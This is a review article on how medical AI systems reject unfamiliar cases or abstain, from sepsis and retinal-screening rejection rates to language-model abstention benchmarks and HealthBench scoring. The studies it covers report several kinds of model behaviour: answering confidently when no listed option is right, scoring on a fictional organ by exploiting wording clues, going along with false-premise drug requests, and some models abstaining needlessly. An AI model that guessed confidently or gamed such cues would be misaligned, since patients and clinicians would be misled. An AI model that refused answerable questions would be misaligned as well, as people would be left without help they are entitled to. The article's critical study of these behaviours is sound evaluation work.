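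Dong (2026), in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, tested a model on a disease subtype that was absent from its training data. The study used molecular measurements from 875 patients with breast cancer, which comes in five subtypes. Dong trained the model on four of them and then showed it patients with the fifth, HER2-enriched. Average entropy rose from 0.133 for the known subtypes to 0.271 for the withheld one.

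Dong concludes that entropy is a usable signal of unfamiliar cases. Both average entropies are low, though one is double the other. A prediction of 97% for one subtype and 3% for another has an entropy of about 0.13, and a prediction of 92% and 8% has about 0.28. Complete uncertainty among four subtypes would be 1.39. The model could have produced the same average by being slightly more uncertain about every withheld patient, or by being very uncertain about a fifth of them and almost certain about the rest. Dong gives no AUROC or false-alarm rate, so the result does not show how many of these patients an entropy threshold would catch.

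### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" patient

COMPOSER, a system already used in hospitals, estimates every hour whether a patient in an emergency department or intensive care unit is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how its built-in detector rejects unfamiliar cases.

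1. A neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers.
2. The system compares this list with two stored sets of earlier examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. For each set, it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
4. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, it reports "indeterminate". Otherwise it calculates the risk of sepsis.

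With 1,000 examples in each set, a patient is indeterminate if at most 50 examples in each set are as unusual as the patient. Shashikumar and colleagues found these rejection rates when they tested the system on data from more than 500,000 patients in two US health systems.

| | Hours without sepsis | Hours with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 25–28% | 12–14% |
| Emergency department | 14–16% | 7–10% |

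The rates are well above 5%, probably because the stored examples are not a random sample. The researchers selected them by how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted them, and gave more weight to avoiding missed sepsis than false alarms. An "indeterminate" result may therefore mean that the patient's record has gaps rather than that the patient is unusual.

COMPOSER raised far fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. In intensive care at the second health system, its rate was equivalent to about one false alarm an hour for a 20-bed unit, compared with six for the simpler network. The two systems differed in other ways, so rejection explains only part of this gap. Rejection seems to cause few missed warnings. In a typical group of patients, COMPOSER rejected every relevant hour for about 1% of those with sepsis, so it could not have raised an alert for them.

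It is less clear what a nurse should do with an indeterminate result. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that staff have no obvious reason to treat it differently from a low risk score. They suggest distinguishing between the reasons for an indeterminate result, so that missing data, for example, might prompt a request for more laboratory tests.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) evaluate the introduction of COMPOSER in two emergency departments. Afterwards, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died, compared with 11.4% expected from earlier trends, a relative fall of 17%. The study was not randomised, and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. It evaluated COMPOSER's alerts as a whole, so it cannot show whether the indeterminate label contributed to the fall in deaths.

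*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that handles unfamiliar cases differently from uncertain ones. This version still rejects data-entry errors and unfamiliar patients, but when a familiar patient's risk score falls in an uncertain range, a language model evaluates 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it.

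### How often does retinal screening reject a patient?

Autonomous retinal screening has the longest record of rejecting cases in practice, and its rejection rates vary widely. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the approval study for IDx-DR, enrolled 900 people at US primary care clinics and gave camera operators standardised training. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, an early field study by Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), followed nurses who used Google's system in eleven Thai clinics. The table also includes the German study by Poschkamp and colleagues, the Punjab study by Duggal and colleagues, and one study from the *Barriers and Enablers* review.

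| Setting | Rejected by the software | Ungradable according to human readers |
|---|---|---|
| US approval trial, IDx-DR | 4% of patients | – |
| German diabetes centre, IDx-DR | 26% of patients | 23% of patients |
| Thai clinics, Google's system | about a fifth of images | – |
| Punjab health centre | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% of eyes |
| Study in the review | 36% of images | 16% of images |

In Germany, the photographs themselves were probably the main problem, since an ophthalmologist who saw only the photographs could not make a diagnosis for 401 patients, nearly as many as IDx-DR rejected. In the study from the review, the software rejected more than twice as many images as the ophthalmologist, so many of its rejections may have been unnecessary. The Punjab software had a very low rejection rate because it failed to detect bad images.

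Cataracts, small pupils and photography without pupil-widening drops all make images harder to grade, according to the review, which found ungradable rates of 3–24% in other systems in use. A study of the EyeArt system, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, excluded only 4 of 1,996 images, even though it used no drops and took its images with the same camera model used for most of the German patients. Differences in patients, operators and quality standards presumably explain the rest of the variation.

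Some of the variation comes from how researchers count. If a system needs four good images per patient and 5% of images fail independently, 19% of patients will lack a full set. Failures tend to cluster in the same eyes, so the real figure would be lower, but a rate per image still cannot be compared with a rate per patient. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* counts an image as ungradable whenever the two people checking its quality disagree, which raises the rate. The Thai study *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 31.5% of 7,651 patients needed a referral, but this figure combines eye disease, poor vision and ungradable images. A clinic planning its appointments would need a separate figure for each.

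## Do language models decline medical questions they cannot answer?

Retinal screening systems have a built-in check that rejects bad photographs. A language model usually has no such check, so it has to decline in the text of its answer. Researchers mostly test this with medical exam questions, which are plentiful and have known answers. They alter a question so that the model cannot answer it properly, then count how often the model picks an answer anyway.

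### How to make an exam question unanswerable

Suppose a question describes a man with crushing chest pain whose heart tracing shows the typical signs of a heart attack. The options are heart attack, acid reflux, panic attack and pulled muscle. Researchers can alter the question in several ways, and the correct response depends on the change.

| Change | What the model sees | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
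| Remove the right answer | The full case, without "heart attack" as an option | Reject all the options |
| Delete a key fact | The case without the heart tracing | Say that more information is needed |
| Hide the question | Only the four options | Decline to answer |
| Add an abstention option | The full case, with "I abstain" as a fifth option | Choose "heart attack" |
| Invent a disease or organ | A question about treating a disease that does not exist | Say that the disease is unknown |
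| Insert a false premise | A question about whether Tylenol is safer than acetaminophen | Point out that they are the same drug |

Most studies make two changes at once, such as removing the right answer and adding an option to abstain. Adding the option while leaving the rest of the question unchanged shows how often a model abstains unnecessarily.

### CLEAR: 17 models and three ways to decline

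Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *CLEAR*, collecting more than 2.6 million answers from 15 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used two sets of exam questions, MedQA (from the US medical licensing examination) and MedMCQA. They also used JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are difficult real cases from a group of medical journals, posed with the question "What would you do next?"

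The researchers first gave each model the right answer alongside one or more wrong ones, then replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". With three wrong answers, a model that picked at random would choose the replacement 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 answered 78.5% of the JAMA cases correctly when the right answer was among the options. When the right answer was missing and "None of the Above" was offered, the model chose it in 51% of cases and a wrong answer in the rest. When offered "I don't know" or "I need assistance" instead, it chose them in 25% and 20% of cases respectively, which is no better than picking at random. The averages across all 17 models followed the same order in all three question sets. Even when the only other option was a wrong answer, the models asked for assistance 36% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected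 from picking at random.

Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two abilities the "humility deficit":

humility deficit = accuracy with the right answer present − rate of choosing "None of the Above" with it missing

For GPT-5.2 on the JAMA cases, this is 78.5 − 50.7 = 27.8 percentage points. The average for the 17 models is 26.5 points.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering narrowed the gap a little. On average, they chose "None of the Above" more often, by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. Their accuracy on the ordinary questions hardly changed on the two exam sets but fell by 2.0 points on the JAMA cases, which accounts for nearly half of the narrowing of the JAMA gap. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ordinary JAMA questions fell by 13 points.

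In another version, the models could choose "None of the Above" if they could rule out every answer, or "I don't know" if they were unsure. They chose "I don't know" in 5–9% of cases on average, depending on the question set, and a wrong answer in 52–71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

According to the abstract, merely offering "I don't know" also makes models choose more wrong answers. The evidence for this from GPT-5.2 is weak. Its wrong answers rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA, but with step-by-step reasoning they fell on the JAMA cases and rose on MedQA. The OpenAI models answered only 400 questions from each set, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

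### Is "None of the Above" an admission of doubt?

When every other listed answer is wrong, "None of the Above" is the right answer. A model that correctly identified the heart attack in the earlier example could choose it with complete confidence. The test therefore measures whether a model can reject a plausible wrong answer, which is useful to know, but not whether it can detect its own uncertainty.

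"I don't know" has the opposite problem, because it would be untrue if the model can identify the heart attack and detect that the option is missing. The only alternative is an answer the model can rule out. "I don't know" is still the cautious choice, but the drop from 51% to 25% may partly reflect how awkward the question is. Familiarity could matter too, since exams often have "None of the Above" as the right answer but hardly ever "I don't know".

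Guo and colleagues interpret the order differently. They think models avoid options that give them less authority, and they attribute this to training from human feedback, which can teach a model to go along with a request when it should object. Either may be true, but the study did not compare any model before and after such training.

The JAMA cases raise a further difficulty because they ask about the next step in a patient's care. When the best step is removed from the options, another may still be acceptable. A doctor who could not order a biopsy might reasonably order a scan. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how close the wrong answers were to the right one. They also did not give the altered questions to doctors, so nobody knows how often a doctor would have rejected all the remaining options.

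The number of options also affects the rates. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in 84% of JAMA cases with one wrong answer and 51% with three. Part of that fall is to be expected, because random choice would drop from 50% to 25%. One way to allow for this is to calculate how far a rate has moved from chance towards perfection:

adjusted rate = (rate − chance) / (1 − chance)

With this adjustment, GPT-5.2's rate falls from 68% with one wrong answer to 34% with three, while its adjusted accuracy falls only from 80% to 71%. Extra wrong answers do seem to reduce the model's ability to reject a list more than its ability to find a right answer.

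CLEAR offered "None of the Above" only when it was correct, so no adjustment to the results can show how often models would choose it when a listed answer was right. A model that chose it every time it was offered would have scored 100%.

### MedAbstain: removing a fact or adding an option

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions with missing information rather than missing answers. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, uses 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one that mattered most for the answer and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then gave the models four versions of each question.

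| | No abstention option | Abstention option added |
|---|---|---|
| All facts present | Original question | Abstention should be unnecessary |
| Key fact removed | Model has to guess | Abstention is usually right |

Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. Adding the abstention option enlarged the sets more than removing the key fact did, and doing both enlarged them most. They conclude that giving models an explicit option to abstain increases their uncertainty and makes them safer.

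However, an extra option can enlarge prediction sets by itself. If a model assigns probabilities at random, its sets must include 90% of the options on average to contain the right answer 90% of the time. That is 3.6 options out of 4, or 4.5 out of 5, so a fifth option adds almost one answer to the sets even though the probabilities are still random. Removing a fact leaves the number of options unchanged, so the comparison favours the abstention option. A fairer test would add a plainly wrong fifth option, such as "broken toe" for the man with chest pain, and check whether "I abstain" enlarged the sets by more.

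The scoring is also a problem because each question keeps its original answer as the reference standard after the key fact is removed, so a model that abstains for good reason loses accuracy. A fall in accuracy on those questions could therefore mean that the model is guessing badly or that it is abstaining appropriately.

The models rarely abstained, but the prompts did little to encourage it. The prompts included a statement that only one option was correct and an instruction to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", but no explanation of when to abstain. Adding worked examples made almost no difference, even though "abstain" was the right answer in a quarter of the examples for questions with missing facts. Step-by-step prompting didn't help much either, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their built-in "thinking" mode on.

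Researchers need to measure needless abstention because some questions remain answerable after a fact is removed. In a small human check, annotators judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 questions with a fact removed. The other 11 still contained enough information to answer. The Qwen models tested abstained on 5 of the 38 and 2 of the 11.

| | Clinician would abstain | Clinician would answer |
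|---|---|---|
| Model abstained | 5 (13%) | 2 (18%) |
| Model answered | 33 | 9 |

Machcha and colleagues report that 5 of the model's 7 abstentions (71%) were right and conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. But 78% of the questions called for abstention, so a model that abstained on random questions would be right about as often. The seven abstentions give no sign that the model could tell which questions called for abstention, though seven is too few to establish much.

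### Hidden questions and an invented organ

Hiding the whole question is a clearer test of abstention than removing one fact, because the remaining facts might arguably be enough for an answer. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) include this test in MedQAbstain, a benchmark described in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. They removed the right answers from existing medical questions and added an "I abstain" option, which they presented as a safety decision with consequences for the patient. The models rarely chose it in any setting, even when they could not see the question.

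This avoids one weakness of MedAbstain, because the models were told what was at stake. It is also hard to attribute the result to a wrong option being nearly right, because no option can be right without a question.

A model may still have some basis for guessing. *ReMedQA*, by the same group (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), found that some large models got more than 50% of ordinary exam questions right with the question hidden. The model may have seen the question during training, and the options themselves contain clues. The right one may be longer or more carefully worded, for example. Looking for such clues earns marks in an exam, but in a clinic it would lead a model to recommend something without knowing what was wrong with the patient.

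In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a fictional organ, the Glianorex, so that the models could not rely on remembered medical facts. They used language models to write textbooks about the organ and multiple-choice questions in English and French. Other models, which had not seen the textbooks, averaged 64% on the questions. Physicians scored 27%, about what guessing among four options would give.

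The physicians scored as one would expect of people who know nothing about an organ that doesn't exist. The models apparently did better by using clues in the wording, test-taking strategies and made-up reasoning. However, the test counts the fictional textbook's answer as correct, so a model can score well by guessing well. The test does not measure how often a model would have told a patient that there is no such organ.

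Questions with false premises come closer to that situation. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study, *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), which found that models tended to comply with illogical medical requests, such as those that treated a drug's brand and generic names as two different drugs. The models often justified their answers confidently. Declining such a request without explanation would not be enough, because the patient would still believe the false premise.

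### Can a stricter prompt help without causing needless abstention?

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, included the comparison that CLEAR lacks. They took 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a collection from African medical schools, and removed the right answer from half the questions in each set. They mixed the altered and intact questions without labelling them. The models could choose one of the listed answers or leave the choice blank and give a reason for abstaining.

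The researchers tried two prompts. In the ordinary one, they asked the model to act as a careful clinician and allowed it to abstain. In the stricter one, they also told it to abstain unless it was highly confident that an option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model still chose an answer when every option was wrong.

| Model | MedQA: ordinary / stricter prompt | AfriMed-QA: ordinary / stricter prompt |
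|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% / 48% | 53% / 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% / 42% | 68% / 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% / 29% | 73% / 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% / 53% | 74% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% / 65% | 82% / 66% |

With the stricter prompt, every model did better on the altered questions. Grok 3 improved most, but it also lost more accuracy on the intact questions than the other four models, which lost an average of only 1 percentage point. Part of Grok 3's improvement therefore came from abstaining more often in general. Judged on the altered questions alone, it would have looked like the best of the five.

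Accuracy on intact questions is a reasonable check on needless abstention, because it falls only if a model declines or changes an answer it would have got right. But the check works only if the intact questions are answerable, and some exam questions are not. Griot's *A Methodology for Developing and Integrating Large Language Models* gives examples of malformed questions in MedQA itself. A model that declined one of these because it was malformed would be marked wrong.

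GPT-5.4's result also suggests that the form of the abstention option strongly affects how often models abstain. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 abstained on 36% of MedQA questions with four wrong answers. In CLEAR, the older GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" on 65% of MedQA questions with the same number of wrong answers. The prompts and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that models reject a list more often when the rejection looks like an ordinary exam answer.

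These tests also do not predict how a model will behave in conversation. Handler and colleagues gave the same five models 191 open-ended queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice. Claude Opus 4.7, the worst of the five on the altered exam questions, gave inappropriate guidance least often (59%). A hospital that chose a chatbot by its multiple-choice abstention rate could therefore end up with one that gives inappropriate guidance more often than the alternatives.

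### Do larger models know their limits better?

Guo and colleagues conclude that the humility deficit grows as models get larger. The table compares the smallest and largest models in four families, using the paper's detailed results for the JAMA cases, with three wrong answers. Size is given in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. OpenAI does not publish sizes, so the last row compares an older model with a newer one.

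| Models | Accuracy | Chose "None of the Above" | Humility deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: 1B / 27B | 30.5% / 58.7% | 7.3% / 19.5% | 23.2 / 39.2 |
| Llama 3: 1B / 70B | 24.4% / 67.2% | 24.0% / 31.7% | 0.4 / 35.5 |
| Qwen 2.5: 1.5B / 72B | 38.7% / 61.3% | 12.9% / 21.0% | 25.8 / 40.3 |
| Qwen 3: 4B / 32B | 50.7% / 60.7% | 25.2% / 34.4% | 25.5 / 26.3 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-5.2 | 69.2% / 78.5% | 29.8% / 50.7% | 39.4 / 27.8 |

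The deficit grew with model size in three families and was almost flat in Qwen 3. In all four families, the largest model rejected wrong answers more often than the smallest, but the deficit grew in three because accuracy improved faster than rejection did. The smallest Llama model has the lowest deficit of all 17 models only because it does no better than random choice at either task. A low deficit is therefore evidence of humility only if the model is also accurate.

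Some mid-sized models rejected wrong answers more often than larger ones from the same family. On MedQA, for example, Llama 8B chose "None of the Above" for 78% of questions and Llama 70B for 41%. But when prompted to reason step by step, the two models chose it at nearly the same rate, about 53% and 54%.

On the JAMA cases in *CLEAR*, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" more often than any other model, and its deficit was well below GPT-4o's. These detailed results contradict the paper's discussion, which says that GPT-5.2 combined the highest accuracy with the lowest abstention rate.

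Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall simply because a model becomes more accurate, so a larger model's lower ECE may not mean that it recognises its limits better. In Boie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had a lower ECE than its two smaller versions, but every question listed the right answer among its options. Suppose a model states 90% confidence every time. Its ECE would be 0.054 at GPT-5-nano's accuracy (84.6%) and 0.011 at GPT-5's accuracy (91.1%). The model would look much better calibrated without having learned anything about its limits, and it would still state 90% confidence if the right answer were missing.

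A larger model can have both a better ECE and a larger humility deficit. ECE reflects how well the model's confidence fits questions it can mostly answer, while the humility deficit depends on how it handles questions where none of the listed answers is correct. If an overconfident model becomes more accurate, its ECE improves, but its humility deficit grows unless its ability to reject wrong answers improves just as fast.

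MetaMedQA measures both models' confidence and whether they recognise unanswerable questions. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, built it from multiple-choice questions, including some that lacked the right answer and some that nobody could answer. They found serious weaknesses in all twelve models they tested. The models often answered confidently even when the right option was absent.

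*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with a small older model, GPT-4.1-nano, and the much stronger GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these studies.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC for error ranking | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
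| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The stronger model did better on every measure here. Its improvement in ECE could have come largely from accuracy, which rose much more than confidence did. Greater accuracy alone does not raise the AUROC, so it cannot explain the improvement in error ranking. GPT-5.5 also recognised far more of the questions with no right answer. It cannot have done this by rejecting questions indiscriminately, because it got only 15% of the test wrong, counting any needless rejections.

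The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models also differ in age and training. GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise about a third of the missing answers and 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence remained high when it was wrong.

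## Do language models ask for missing information, hand over or warn in time?

Most of the exam tests give a model only one way to decline, such as the single option to abstain in MedAbstain and MedQAbstain. A model should ask when a fact is missing and defer when a case is beyond its ability, but these tests cannot show which of the two it would have done.

### Decide, ask or defer

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let language models ask or defer as separate actions. They took 50 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients, and prepared four versions of each, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. They put all 200 versions through the same steps.

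1. The model sees the patient's age and sex, the evidence revealed so far and a list of possible diagnoses. Nothing in the prompt indicates how much evidence is still hidden.
2. The model decides (gives a diagnosis), asks for more information or defers to a clinician.
3. If it asks, it sees a list of the questions whose answers are still hidden and picks one.
4. The answer comes from the patient's record, and the model must then decide or defer.

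The second step is a fair test only because the prompt leaves out how much evidence remains. If the prompt stated that half the record was missing, a model could ask for the missing information every time without judging the evidence.

The three models behaved very differently, and at least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 versions.

| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was left to reveal |
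|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% | 2% |

The last column covers only the 50 versions with full evidence. Gemini decided in 92% of those and in 92% of cases when a quarter of the evidence was missing.

The test cannot show whether Qwen was too cautious or Gemini not cautious enough, because DDXPlus has a reference diagnosis for each patient but no reference standard for when to ask or defer. Qwen's requests for more information on full evidence may not have been mistakes, since it had no way to determine that the record was complete, and a doctor given the same symptoms and history might well have wanted a blood test. The settings also differed, since Yang and Wu turned off GPT's reasoning and left the other two models on their defaults.

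### How many wrong diagnoses come too early?

Yang and Wu define an unsafe premature decision as a wrong diagnosis that the model gives before it has all the evidence:

unsafe premature decision rate = wrong diagnoses on incomplete evidence / all cases with incomplete evidence

In a comparison run where Qwen could only decide or abstain, it gave 23 wrong diagnoses in the 150 cases with incomplete evidence (15.3%).

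Many of these errors would probably have occurred even if Qwen had waited, despite what the name suggests, because Qwen was also wrong in 9 of the 50 cases with full evidence (18%). As with selective risk, a low rate means little without the number of correct diagnoses.

The next table compares that run with the one in which Qwen could also ask. The counts for the second run were calculated from the published percentages.

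| Outcome for Qwen | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis, evidence incomplete at the start | 23 | 28 |
| Wrong diagnosis, full evidence | 9 | 2 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked when nothing was left to reveal | – | 25 |

When Qwen could also ask for missing information, it made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only 2 fewer wrong ones overall. The improvement on full evidence is less useful than it looks, because half of those cases ended in a request that nobody could fulfil. In the cases that started with incomplete evidence, the unsafe premature decision rate rose by five cases to 28 in 150 (18.7%). That increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign that being able to ask made Qwen safer.

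To test whether Qwen was asking for the wrong things, Yang and Wu took the 105 cases in which it asked and hidden facts remained, and compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random from the same hidden list. Qwen went on to give a diagnosis in 68% of cases with the chosen fact and 57% with the random one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (1 to 20 points) excluded zero, but an exact test gave p = 0.052, so Yang and Wu call the result inconclusive. The chosen facts led to 11 more diagnoses, of which 6 were right and 5 wrong. At best, they made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

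### Why asking does not always help

This kind of test began with *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which turned exam questions into conversations. The model was first shown only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A second program played the patient and answered questions by selecting facts from the full record. At every turn, the model could ask another question or give its final answer.

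By default, the models always answered without asking for more information. When Li and colleagues gave them the option to ask questions, the models still asked none in most cases, and their accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% in relative terms. The GPT-3.5 figures, now long out of date, show this pattern.

| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and main complaint | 45.6% |
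| The same, with the choice to ask | 42.2% |
| The same, with the best method for deciding when to ask | 50.2% |
| The whole record from the start | 55.8% |

The chance to ask questions lowered accuracy partly because GPT-3.5 repeated itself and asked for information the record did not contain. When Li and colleagues deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, exceeding the level GPT-3.5 reached without asking any questions. GPT-3.5 had obtained useful facts but used them poorly when they were in dialogue form.

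In the best method, the model explained what information was missing and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times and asked another question if the average rating was too low. The explanations seem to have improved the content of its questions more than their timing. *ALFA* (2025) later used the same framework to study the questions alone, keeping the ask-or-answer step fixed and swapping in different question writers.

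*KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy that relies less on the model's self-assessment. It uses a map of medical knowledge built from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines, with about 22,000 entries and over 100,000 links between them. After each patient reply, the system searches the map for related facts, ranks them by relevance to that patient and passes the top ones to the model, which then asks another question or answers. For example, if a patient with abdominal pain takes HIV medicines, the search can find the link between some of those drugs and pancreatitis.

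Dang and colleagues compared KnowGuard with other methods on three sets of cases, using GPT-4 throughout. These are averages over the three sets for the strongest version of each method.

| Method | Accuracy | Turns in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| KnowGuard | 73.1% | 5.7 |
| Yes-or-no judgement that the evidence is enough | 69.2% | 13.0 |
| Five-point confidence rating, as in MediQ | 64.4% | 5.7 |
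| Numerical confidence score | 61.4% | 4.1 |
| Long guideline documents added to the prompt | 58.3% | 2.6 |

The fairest comparison is with MediQ's rating, because the two methods asked questions about equally often. KnowGuard was almost 9 points more accurate, but some of that advantage may come from tuning. Its ranking depends on five weights, and changing a single one lowered accuracy by up to 5 points. In nearly every comparison, the published weight was the best of three values on the test cases themselves. If Dang and colleagues used those results to choose the weights, the advantage would probably be smaller on new cases. KnowGuard also has no way to defer, so it must eventually answer even when no further question would help.

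### Does confidence fall when evidence disappears?

Another approach is to remove evidence and see whether the system becomes less confident. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* with Decision2Care, a system that orders tests for emergency patients and then diagnoses them. It answers only when its confidence reaches 0.70 and defers all other cases.

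The researchers ran it on the records of 546 real admissions covering 12 diseases. They then repeated the runs without the patient's history, and again with the decisive test results replaced by normal ones.

| Evidence | Accuracy on all cases | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Wrong diagnoses among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.5% | 49.7% | 98.5% | 4 |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% | about 5 |
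| Decisive results made normal | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% | about 4 |

(The 98.5% and the 4 errors come from a single run with 49.3% coverage. The other two error counts follow from the published percentages.)

The system's confidence fell, and it fell a lot when the results pointed the wrong way. Its selective risk (the error rate among the cases it answered) still rose from 1.5% to 15.7%, but it answered so few cases by then that the number of patients with a wrong and unflagged diagnosis hardly changed. The accuracy of 22.2% isn't a fair measure of its skill either, because the reference standard was still the original diagnosis, and a doctor who saw a normal result in place of the decisive one would often have missed that diagnosis too.

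This caution was expensive. With complete evidence, Decision2Care deferred 277 cases, and it had the right diagnosis in 210 of them.

In all four cases that the system kept and got wrong, its confidence jumped after a single imaging report. In one, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system adopted that diagnosis. The recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the system had never ordered the blood test for pancreatic enzymes. When Bao and colleagues added the missing result, the diagnosis stayed the same but confidence fell to 0.62, so the system would have sent the case to a clinician if it had ordered the test.

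Decision2Care returns a probability for each option on a list and writes no text, so its results are of little use for predicting whether a chatbot would word its answer more cautiously when evidence is missing.

### How HealthBench scores a cautious answer

Evaluators need a marking scheme to judge wording. The best-known one is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists HealthBench's seven themes, which include emergency referrals, context seeking (asking for missing information) and responding under uncertainty.

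Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a language model judges whether the answer meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula for one conversation:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points available

The overall score is the average over all conversations, with a minimum of zero. Suppose a woman writes that her father's speech has become slurred and his arm is weak. The criteria and both answers below are invented.

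| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Asks when the symptoms began | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains that only a scan can show the cause | +5 | No | Yes |
| States as a fact that it is a migraine | −8 | No | No |
| Score | | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |

Answer 2 could lead to the father's death, but it scores the same as Answer 1. An overall HealthBench score cannot show whether a model refers emergencies in time, so an evaluator has to check that theme's scores separately. Omissions like this one may matter more than false statements. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.6, the model it started from, lost points mostly by leaving out required content.

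Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts its scores for length. On the main test, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains 2.99 points for every 500 below. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both adjusted and unadjusted scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant: adjusted / unadjusted | GPT-5.6 Sol: adjusted / unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
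| HealthBench | 51.4 / 50.9 | 55.0 / 52.1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 / 21.3 | 31.4 / 27.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 / 40.7 | 54.0 / 56.6 |

On the main test, only 1.2 of the 3.6 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained came from meeting more criteria, and the rest came from shorter answers. None of the gain on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, came from changes in length. The length adjustment discourages padding, but it also penalises caution, since a warning of 250 characters lowers the score on the main test by about 1.5 points unless it meets a criterion. These scores date from August 2026. OpenAI has since tested GPT-6 Astra, and corrected its HealthBench results in September because of a faulty configuration.

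The published table does not break the scores down by theme. The nearest thing to a breakdown is OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), in which physicians compared answers from several models with answers written by other physicians. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed a warning sign, missed a needed referral or failed to ask for context than older models or the physicians who wrote answers. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it covers missed referrals but not needless ones.

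### Disclaimers and warnings

Counting disclaimers is much simpler than applying a marking scheme. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 patient questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They searched the answers for statements such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count advice to see a doctor, because it does not mention the model's own limits.

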